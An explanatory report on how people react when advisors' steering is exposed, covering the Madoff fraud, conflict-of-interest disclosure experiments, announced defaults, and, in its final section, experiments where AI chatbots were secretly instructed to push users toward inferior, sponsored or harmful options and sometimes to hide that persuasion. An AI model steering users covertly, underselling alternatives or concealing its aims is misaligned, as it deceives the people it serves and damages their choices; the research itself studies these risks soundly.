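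The results would be misleading if places with many victims had reacted differently to the crisis itself. Madoff had targeted older, wealthy Jewish investors, who might have become more cautious in any financial crash. The researchers therefore compared advisers in areas with similar ages, incomes, wealth and religious composition, and found a slightly larger effect. The two groups had followed similar trends before the fraud came to light, and accounting for local house prices made little difference to the result. These checks can't rule out every hidden difference between the places, but they make the fraud the most likely explanation.

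Gurun and colleagues estimated that investors withdrew $363 billion because of the damage to trust. Other versions of their model gave totals between $318 billion and $430 billion, but that range covers only the choice of model. The standard error of the main estimate implies a wider range, from roughly $80 billion to $640 billion, and even the low end is several times what the court ordered Madoff to repay. The total also applies the same percentage effect to small and very large advisers, so it would be too high if large firms' clients reacted less. It would be too low if the fraud reduced trust equally everywhere, since a comparison between places can't detect that.

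At least 27% of the withdrawn money went into banks. Deposits rose by about 4% more at branches in areas with more victims. The researchers found no sign that investors had reversed their withdrawals within four years of the exposure.

Moving money to a bank protected people from theft by an adviser, but it could be expensive. American shares returned 28% in 2009, so someone who moved $100,000 out of shares at the start of that year missed a gain of about $28,000. Nobody could have known that in advance. Suppose an adviser's investments normally earn 4 percentage points a year more than a bank account, and a thief would take everything. Fear of theft alone then justifies moving only if the investor thinks the chance of theft is about 4% a year or more. One fraud, even an enormous one, hardly supports such a high estimate for an ordinary adviser. Betrayal aversion may have added to the fear,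 and investors who were frightened of the market had another reason to prefer a bank.

As a result, uninvolved advisers with clients in the more affected regions were over 40% more likely to close than comparable firms. About 3% of advisers closed in 2009 and 2010, so this amounts to roughly one extra closure per hundred advisers.

Investors withdrew more from firms that ran private funds, as Madoff's firm effectively did, and much less from advisers who also gave financial planning, such as help with retirement. In the study's main estimate, the effect was about three-quarters smaller for advisers who offered planning. Gurun and colleagues think that planning builds personal trust, which protected these advisers when trust in their profession fell. Planning may also have made leaving harder, because clients who leave have to explain their family, debts and retirement plans to somebody new.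 Clients who seek planning may also differ from other investors.

Whether an adviser held clients' cash or securities, known as having custody, seems to have influenced clients less, though it is a more useful distinction because stealing is much harder without custody. *Madoff rip-off shattered trust, changed investment behavior* (Schwartz, 2017) reports that advisers who could steal from their clients lost more business. The study's estimate points that way but isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood why custody mattered. If so, some clients left honest advisers who could hardly have stolen from them, while others stayed with advisers who could.

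### What makes leaving more likely

The Honey and Madoff cases suggest five conditions that make people more likely to leave an exposed advisor: they suffered a direct loss, switching is easy, an acceptable substitute exists, it is clear who is to blame, and they hear the news from people they know. Nobody has measured all five conditions on a common scale, so the entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence about each case.

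| Case | Direct loss | Switching cost | Acceptable substitute | Clear culprit | News from people one knows | What users did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | Small for users (missed discounts), larger for creators; both alleged | Very low | Yes: other ways to find coupons, or none | Yes | Partly: YouTubers they followed | Chrome users fell from over 20 million to about 13 million |
| Madoff | Very large for victims; others feared the same | Moderate | Yes: bank deposits | Yes, but distrust spread to other advisers | Yes | Investors withdrew an estimated $363 billion from uninvolved advisers |
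| Facebook | Hard for most users to see | High: friends and history | Weak | Partly: outsiders shared the blame in 2018 | Mostly from the media | Daily users kept growing, though activity may have fallen |
| Baidu | Very large for Wei's family, invisible to most users | Low | Weak: China had blocked Google | Partly: the hospital made the false claims | Mostly from social media and the press | About 97% of people using general search engines on phones still used it |

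People can also leave because of someone else's direct loss. Most of the investors who withdrew money after the Madoff fraud had lost nothing to him, but they could easily imagine losing their savings as their neighbours had. Honey's users had much less at stake. Some may have removed the extension out of loyalty to creators they liked, but the user counts don't show why people left.

Spillover of distrust to other advisors tends to keep users with an exposed one, but an acceptable substitute can change that. After the Madoff fraud, investors who came to distrust advisers in general could still move their money to banks, which they considered safe. Users who distrust all search engines have no comparable substitute.

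When the culprit is clear, users know whom to leave, as they did with Honey. But after the Madoff fraud, investors also left other advisers, even though everyone knew who had stolen the money. They may have concluded that if a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange could deceive regulators for years, a less prominent adviser could too.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when several conditions occur together. Honey and Facebook differ in almost every column, any of which could explain why Honey lost a larger share of its users. The outcomes aren't comparable either, since one is a sum of money and the others are counts of people. Honey and Madoff are in the table because many people left, so the conditions they share may look more decisive than they are. A fair test would also include cases where most of the conditions were met but few people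 left.

The Madoff study offers better evidence on how news travels, because it compares many places after the same exposure. The culprit was the same everywhere and everyone had access to banks, yet withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations. The effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch. Gurun and colleagues infer that distrust spread mainly through social networks and less through the media. Local newspapers may have contributed by covering the fraud more heavily where victims lived. Jewish investors also had reason to feel that a similar fraudster might target them, even if they didn't know a victim.

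## Does telling people about steering in advance protect them, or the advisor?

People have usually acted on the advice by the time the steering is exposed. Policymakers most often propose telling them earlier, by having advisors disclose conflicts of interest such as commissions. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts include disclosure. But in several laboratory experiments, advisors gave worse advice when listeners knew about the conflict, and in others people followed advice more often although they trusted it less. Researchers have also tested announcing nudges, which steer people through the way a choice is presented. Announcing a nudge usually doesn't weaken it much, which is convenient for the designer but means the announcement does little to help people resist.

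### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. Each of the 147 participants was either an advisor or an estimator. Advisors examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an advisor's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down a guess.

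Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisors was paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. The other advisors were conflicted because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. About half of the estimators with conflicted advisors saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing that the advisor's pay depended on a high guess. The rest saw no note.

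Advisors also privately recorded what they really thought each jar was worth, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The difference between this private estimate and their advice shows how much they exaggerated.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
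| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset this. The average advice rose by $4.00, while the gap between advice and guess widened by only $2.67, so guesses ended up $1.33 higher. The increase in error was statistically significant, but the extra discounting and the rise in guesses were not. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

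The jars were worth $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average guess with disclosure. But individual guesses missed in both directions, so the disclosure group still had the largest average error of the three. Even the advisors who were paid for accuracy tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it ended up further away. Cain therefore recalculated the results as if each jar were worth what those advisors had privately thought. Disclosure still reduced estimators' earnings, from $1.89 to $1.42.

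He and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants estimated more accurately. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

### Why the warning fell short

Unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, estimators didn't know how strong the advisor's bias was, because the note gave only its direction. They hadn't seen the advisors' pay table and couldn't tell how scrupulous a particular advisor was. They also got a random advisor each round, so they had little chance to learn anyone's habits. Learning each jar's true value after the last three rounds didn't noticeably help them, though three rounds may be too few to learn much.

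People also find it hard to ignore a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as what the population of the United States was (then 281 million). Before the students answered, they saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

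Cain gives two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosure. An advisor who expects listeners to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the advisor's conscience, since exaggerating to someone who knows about the commission can feel fair. Psychologists call this moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports experiments on both.

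In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment from Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. Advisors again gave more biased advice with disclosure. But like the original, the replication found little or no evidence that disclosure raised advisees' estimates or made them less accurate. The effect on advisors is therefore better established than the harm to advisees.

### Following advice that one trusts less

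Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In the first of six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh met in pairs of one advisor and one chooser. The chooser could roll one of two dice for prizes, and die A had better prizes than die B. In a test without advisors, 98% of people preferred A. But most advisors would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B.

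Choosers could see the full list of prizes, so they hardly needed advice. Even so, 42% picked die B when the advisor did not disclose the conflict of interest, and 76% picked it when the advisor had to write that "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

The disclosure worked as a warning. Among choosers whose advisor recommended B, agreement that the advisor had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. But these choosers also felt more uncomfortable about refusing the advice and had a stronger wish to help the advisor. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure becomes a request for a favour, like a beggar's. They doubt that real generosity explains the effect, since choosers who heard the disclosure were less pleased with their choice.

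The prizes were small, and people may give up a chance at a $20 voucher to avoid an awkward moment. But disclosure still raised the share choosing B, from 30% to 75%, when the researchers made die A worth about two and a half times as much. Someone who had only surveyed trust would have concluded that the disclosure worked as a warning, even though it led more people to choose the die the advisor recommended.

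Later experiments in the series changed how the choosers learned of the conflict. When the advisor disclosed it in person, 75% picked B, compared with 53% when a note from the researchers disclosed it. In another experiment, the share was 77% after a disclosure in person, 60% after a note that the advisor knew about, and 43% when the advisor didn't know that the chooser had been told. Trust was about the same each time, so the differences in choice probably came from the social pressure.

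Privacy also reduced the pressure but didn't remove it. After a personal disclosure, 71% of choosers picked B in front of the advisor, but only 41% stuck with B once the advisor had left and they could reconsider. Even among people who made their only choice alone, 42% picked B after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. They had still met the advisor and knew the advisor would later find out.

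The notes from the researchers are probably a closer comparison than a label on a search result, which involves no advisor whom the user might disappoint. But every group in the two experiments with notes received a disclosure, so those experiments can't show whether an impersonal warning is better than no warning.

### When disclosure improves advice

Disclosure can also reduce advisors' bias. Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which it did so when someone could punish bad advice, or when the advisor dealt with the same person repeatedly and had a reputation to protect. They also think disclosure would be more useful to people who could easily get a second opinion, because those people could then see which advisors had no conflict of interest.

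Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, put coin-jar advisors into a market where reputation mattered. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. Competition gives an advisor a reason to be honest only if clients can eventually recognise good advice, which is easy with coins because they can be counted.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the favourable experiments have little bearing on medicine, because disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. A doctor who receives research funding from a drug company may sincerely believe that the company's drug is best. Her patient then has no lie to detect, and may never learn whether another drug would have worked better.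 This objection seems strong for medicine but weaker for something like a hotel recommendation, which a guest can judge after one night.

### Publishing payments to doctors

American law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and a public website called Open Payments has listed these payments since September 2014. Companies paid US doctors $8.4 billion in 2017, more than half of it for research, according to Kanter (2019).

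Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed the same Americans around the time the website opened and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already made such payments public under their own laws, so the researchers compared changes in trust there with changes in the other 47 states, where the information was new.

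People's trust in their own doctors, measured on a scale from 5 to 25, fell by 0.56 points more in the 47 states than in the three comparison states. That is 2.7% of the starting level, or roughly the effect of half the people lowering one of their five answers by one step. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but they may be too narrow because the comparison group had only 144 people.

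Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken any money. The others must have been reacting to something more general, and Kanter and colleagues suggest it was news reports about the minority of doctors who received very large sums. About 65% of patients saw a doctor who had received payments, so trust probably also fell in doctors who had received none. The few respondents who knew that their doctor took no money trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than respondents who didn't know either way trusted theirs. They may have trusted the doctor more to begin with, but the result suggests that information about individual doctors could limit the loss of trust in those who take no money.

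The study can't show whether patients changed doctors because of the payments, since its sample included only the 1,388 people who named the same doctor in both surveys. If distrustful patients were more likely to switch, the loss of trust was larger than the study found.

In an experiment at a large American hospital, Sah and other researchers came closer to testing what patients do. The 1,903 patients had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year, and the researchers randomly selected some patients to receive written disclosures of the payments. The disclosures made patients more aware of the payments but did not change their attendance or trust. However, patients may have waited weeks for their appointments, so attendance is a poor measure of which doctor they would choose next time.

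Publication might also help patients who never look at the website, if it changes what doctors accept. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* links mandatory disclosure to more payments to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly food and drink, but a smaller median payment. Its authors think this may have reduced undue influence. Whether it did depends on whether a surgeon's loyalty grows with the size of gifts or with their number, and the payment records can't be used to determine which.

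### Announced nudges

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. Critics of nudges have argued that defaults work only because people don't notice them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say.

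Their participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, aged about 50 on average, and the directives were hypothetical. The form came with boxes already ticked, in favour of comfort in one version and of prolonging life in the other. Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a version with no boxes already ticked. The table gives the share who chose comfort, averaged across five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes.

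| When people made the choice | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| With the default, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| On the blank form, after learning they had had a default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still had an effect after a warning, but that effect was about two-fifths smaller. Alerts about biased search rankings and notice of a chatbot's persuasive aim similarly reduced the influence of the rankings and the chatbot without removing it. After a warning, the default's average effect across all five treatments was still statistically significant, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which the effect was significant.

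The default made no clear difference on one question, the overall goal of care, whether or not people were warned. More than three-quarters of people in every group chose comfort. They apparently knew what they wanted on this question, whereas many had probably never thought about dialysis.

This helps to explain why an announced default often still works. Someone with no firm opinion has little reason to override it, and learning that a form favours one answer doesn't tell them what they would have chosen on a neutral form. Effort usually matters too, since leaving a box alone is easier than changing it, but the second form required everyone to answer again, so effort can't explain the effect that remained there. People may also take a default as a recommendation, though Loewenstein and colleagues largely ruled this out by explaining that other participants had received the opposite default.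 They suggest that the first form may have led people to think of reasons for the answer it favoured, and that these reasons would still seem good after the disclosure.

The warning also left people free to choose, and a box that anyone can untick may not threaten that freedom enough to provoke reactance. Outside the laboratory, an announcement can even strengthen a default by giving a reason for it. An employee who reads "we enrolled you because most people save too little" may well agree and stay enrolled.

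In later research, disclosing a nudge doesn't seem to make it much less effective. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that transparency slightly favoured the behaviour the designers wanted and had no effect on other outcomes. An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, had found no difference, so it is less certain that transparency helps nudges than that it does them no serious harm. According to that version, only two of the studies took place in the field and defaults were overrepresented, so the result may not extend to, say, a feed that reorders itself every day.

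When people behave the same way after disclosure, researchers on nudges count it as a success, but researchers on conflicts of interest would count it as a failure because the steering they study serves the advisor. If a travel site preselects expensive insurance and openly says so, studies of defaults suggest that many customers would still buy it.

### What a disclosure protects

*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which disclosure lowered trust even in honest advisors. A client who rejects good advice because of the warning makes a worse decision. The exception should be advice that goes against the advisor's interest. If a salesperson would earn more on the expensive kettle but recommends the cheap one, a customer who knows about the commission has more reason to believe the recommendation.

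Conflicted advisors may benefit from disclosure even when their clients don't. In the first die-rolling experiment, advisors who recommended the worse die rated their own advice as more honest if they had disclosed the conflict (3.97 against 3.42 out of 5). Choosers saw no difference in honesty between disclosed and undisclosed advice. When the chooser picked B and the advisor won a roll, 62% of the advisors who had disclosed took the better die for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had not. An advisor who has declared a commission is also harder to expose later, whether or not the client understood the declaration.

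A disclosure may therefore protect the user's decision, their trust or the advisor's reputation, and it can protect one without protecting the others. The hospital's letters left trust intact, but attendance records can't show whether patients made better decisions about treatment. Open Payments seems to have lowered trust slightly, which is a loss for patients whose doctors deserved that trust and possibly a gain for the rest. To find out whether a warning protects users, researchers have to compare what people choose after it with what they would have chosen on unbiased advice. The coin-jar experiment allowed that comparison because the researchers knew how much money was in the jar.

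## What do people do in experiments when they learn that an AI assistant was steering them?

In experiments, people seldom notice that an AI assistant is steering them. When researchers reveal the steering after people have made a choice, few change their choice. Warnings given before the choice have ranged from nearly useless to very effective, apparently depending on what they revealed and whether people had an opinion of their own to rely on. These experiments can track reactions more closely than the Facebook or Honey cases can, because researchers choose the hidden aim, decide who learns of it and record what happens next.

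### Steering that goes unnoticed

In *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (PNAS, September 2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisors secret aims. Their 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one clearly the best for the situation. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an advisor for at least ten turns.

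One advisor was neutral, and two had instructions to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the instructions gave these two advisors 100 points if the user ended up with the option they were secretly promoting, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. One of the two also had a set of psychological tactics to use.

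The steering advisors made the odds of preferring an inferior option about five to eight times higher, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two steering advisors helpful in the financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being prompted. Adding tactics to a hidden aim didn't reliably increase the influence, so the aim alone was apparently enough. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice.

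Expertise seems to offer little protection against hidden steering. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked through cases from their own field with an AI model. When the model was instructed to steer them towards harmful options, they chose those options in 49% of targeted decisions, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the steering model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

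People can also mistake an assistant's influence for their own judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in data analysis an AI agent. At each of several steps, the agent leaned towards one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip, and the specialists followed it 86% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Someone who remembers a decision as their own may hear that an assistant was steering its users and assume that it steered other people.

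### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied paid recommendations in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to browse a catalogue of 5,495 books and pick one to receive. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One of the four chatbot versions listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

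| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
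| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The identification score measures how accurately participants named the books the shop had promoted, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group with plain persuasion, only 22.3% noticed a bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placing sponsored books first had little effect in either search or chat. The chatbot's effect more than doubled when it was instructed to persuade, with no significant difference between the five models. Hiding the persuasion reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by a third, so a company that wanted to escape notice would have had to accept fewer sales, at least with these models.

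After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by 5 points from about 38%, so about one in eight of those who had kept it changed their minds.

This average understates how strongly people reacted when the chatbot had successfully steered them, because it includes those who had picked an unsponsored book and learned nothing bad about it. If people with sponsored books had initially kept them as often as everyone else, and only they changed their minds, then more than a fifth of them gave up the book in the plain persuasion group, which is a larger share than 5 points suggests but still a minority.

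Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had truly convinced people, since they kept their books as often after persuasion as without it. Alternatively, few participants may have cared much about the choice. More than six in ten took the dollar at the first opportunity, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

The choice doesn't measure trust in the chatbot either, because someone can resent a chatbot and still want the novel it recommended. Keeping a sponsored book also wasn't necessarily a mistake. The software assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good a match as the others on the list.

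The search group barely reacted to the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that trust built through conversation may be especially fragile, but the search page had hardly influenced anyone's choice, so its users had little to resent. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first is a fairer comparison with the search page. It hadn't influenced choices much either, yet the share of its users who kept their books fell by 3.2 percentage points after the debriefing, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

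### Why the labels did so little

Participants in the labelled group knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. Even so, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a reduction of up to 15 percentage points in the share choosing a promoted book. The comparison is slightly less reliable because the two groups took part about two to three weeks apart.

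The chatbot's methods suggest why a label might not help. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which it often described flatly or with caveats. These flat descriptions and caveats predicted a sponsored choice better than any praise did. A label on the sponsored book doesn't warn the reader that the chatbot is underselling the others. The models also sometimes used the disclosure to promote the book, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

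Debriefing affected the group that saw sponsorship labels as much as the groups that didn't, even though the labelled group already knew which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people had noticed the labels but hadn't connected them to how the chatbot was arguing. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have changed how people saw a recommendation they had accepted as ordinary advertising.

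### Warnings during the conversation

Smith and colleagues exposed steering while it was happening. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and it secretly pushed them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking large risks. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

About half the participants saw an ordinary chat. The rest saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including earlier ones. They could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

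Warnings reduced the average shift in beliefs in the direction the chatbot was steering by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. This is a larger proportional reduction than Epstein and Robertson achieved with their most detailed alert about biased search results.

Such warnings would be hard to provide in a real product because they came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the model chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed that choice. People outside the company that runs an assistant normally can't see such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs hardly more often than chance would predict.

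The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. If warned participants resisted more, the chatbot may have pressed them less, which would explain some of the 12-point difference. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had changed their mind after seeing repeated warnings that it was manipulative.

Warned participants carried on with the conversation without openly pushing back in 40.5% of their messages, for example by thanking the chatbot for a useful idea. They disputed the substance of its advice in 28.4% of messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who more often carried on without resistance also tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. This doesn't show that resisting protected anyone, since people who were harder to persuade probably argued more to begin with.

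The 40.5% figure covers whole conversations, including messages that participants sent before the first warning. The 238 warned participants sent 1,927 messages, or about eight each, so perhaps a third of the messages came before any warning. The share without resistance was therefore probably lower once the warnings began.

Every participant had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment shows how people talk to an advisor they distrust when they have to keep talking, but not how many would have left the conversation. That number would matter more to a company worried about losing users.

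### Trust fell further than intended reliance

Warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and their view of it as ethical by 0.85. Their belief in its capability and their intention to act on its advice fell less, by 0.52 each. Participants thus came to doubt the chatbot's motives more than its competence. Someone who thinks an advisor is selfish but capable may still see some use in its advice.

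Smith and colleagues present the gap between trust and intended reliance as a descriptive pattern, and it rests on what people planned to do.

The researchers later told both groups about the hidden aim. Both groups then rated the advice lower than before, and on three of five measures ratings fell further among people who had seen no warnings. The warned group still rated the advice lower than the unwarned group on every measure. A warning during the conversation may leave a stronger impression than an explanation afterwards, or people may have tried to stay consistent with the ratings they had given minutes earlier.

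General trust in AI assistants also fell in both groups, which looks like spillover from the one assistant that researchers set up to mislead participants. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who saw the warnings. However, no group talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the steering from the effect of taking part and reading a debriefing about manipulation.

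Differences in trust also weren't matched by differences in behaviour in experiments where no steering was revealed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), some participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding, while others received no advice. Those who received advice rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

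In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should adopt a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. The participants then talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards. In general, people who trusted the assistant more also relied on it more. But those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more without trusting it more, so people who express scepticism in a survey might not be cautious when they use an assistant.

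### An AI label compared with the chatbot's instructions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, but a label saying so would not have protected people from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political chatbot. In this experiment, one group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions specified which policy the chatbot should argue for, how it should persuade people, and that it should conceal its goal.

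Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label did not reduce the rise, even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. They probably learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. In the group without a label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one. A label could still be useful on a video in a feed, where viewers may not know that AI produced it.

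Participants who had read the instructions also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable, and favoured stronger penalties, than those who had seen only the AI label. Both differences were modest, at about a third of a point. Those who had read the instructions also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale.

The participants had read an instruction telling the chatbot to conceal the goal, and some may have objected to the concealment more than to the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design can't separate the two. A campaign that announced its aim and didn't tell its chatbot to hide it might lose less goodwill.

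Participants who learned the aim by reading the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 compared with 3.0), even though they could stop after two compulsory exchanges. They also argued back more. Outside a paid study, some people would presumably have ignored a campaign's chatbot once they knew its purpose.

### Why some warnings worked and others failed

The experiments differed in what people learned, when they learned it and who told them.

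| What people learned | When | From whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The political chatbot was an AI system | Before and during the chat | Survey platform | No measurable change in influence |
| The political chatbot's aim, method and concealment | Before the chat | Survey platform | Influence fell by about half |
| The tactic and hidden aim behind the chatbot's replies | During the chat, after the third reply | Chat interface | Influence fell by 78% |
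| The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Before and during the choice | Study instructions and shop labels | No clear change in choices |
| The study's purpose and which books were sponsored | After the choice | Researchers | About 5 points fewer kept their book |

A warning that reveals the chatbot's aim isn't enough to stop the steering, since the book buyers knew which books it was promoting. They may have found it harder to resist than people in the political and advice experiments, who had already rated their own opinion and could stay close to it. A book buyer who ignored the chatbot's recommendations still had to pick from an unfamiliar list, with only its lukewarm descriptions of the other books to go on. People choosing medical treatments on a form with boxes already ticked were in a similar position, and a warning only partly weakened the effect of the default there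 too.

The book buyers may also have noticed the promotion and not minded, since the sponsored books were no worse. That explanation doesn't work for a financial experiment in which following the chatbot meant a lower payout. In Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. A customer who can't tell two similar funds apart has little else to base a choice on, and knowing about the bank's interest doesn't help them identify which of the chatbot's claims are misleading.

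The results may also depend on how researchers measured influence. The two successful warnings reduced changes in stated opinions, while the warnings about books and funds did not change people's choices. Moving a slider back towards an earlier answer is easier than working out which fund is better. Participants may also guess that researchers who warn them about manipulation hope to see them resist it. An experiment that gave people detailed warnings and then recorded a choice with real consequences for them would help settle whether the measure matters.

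Warnings have also failed to stop writing tools from shifting people's opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports on experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested words. Their opinions moved towards the tool's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards stopped this. The research appeared in Science Advances, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

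Those participants had written the biased essays themselves, so they may have come to see the arguments as their own, as the data specialists did. People find it harder to discount a paragraph they remember writing than something a chatbot said about a policy.

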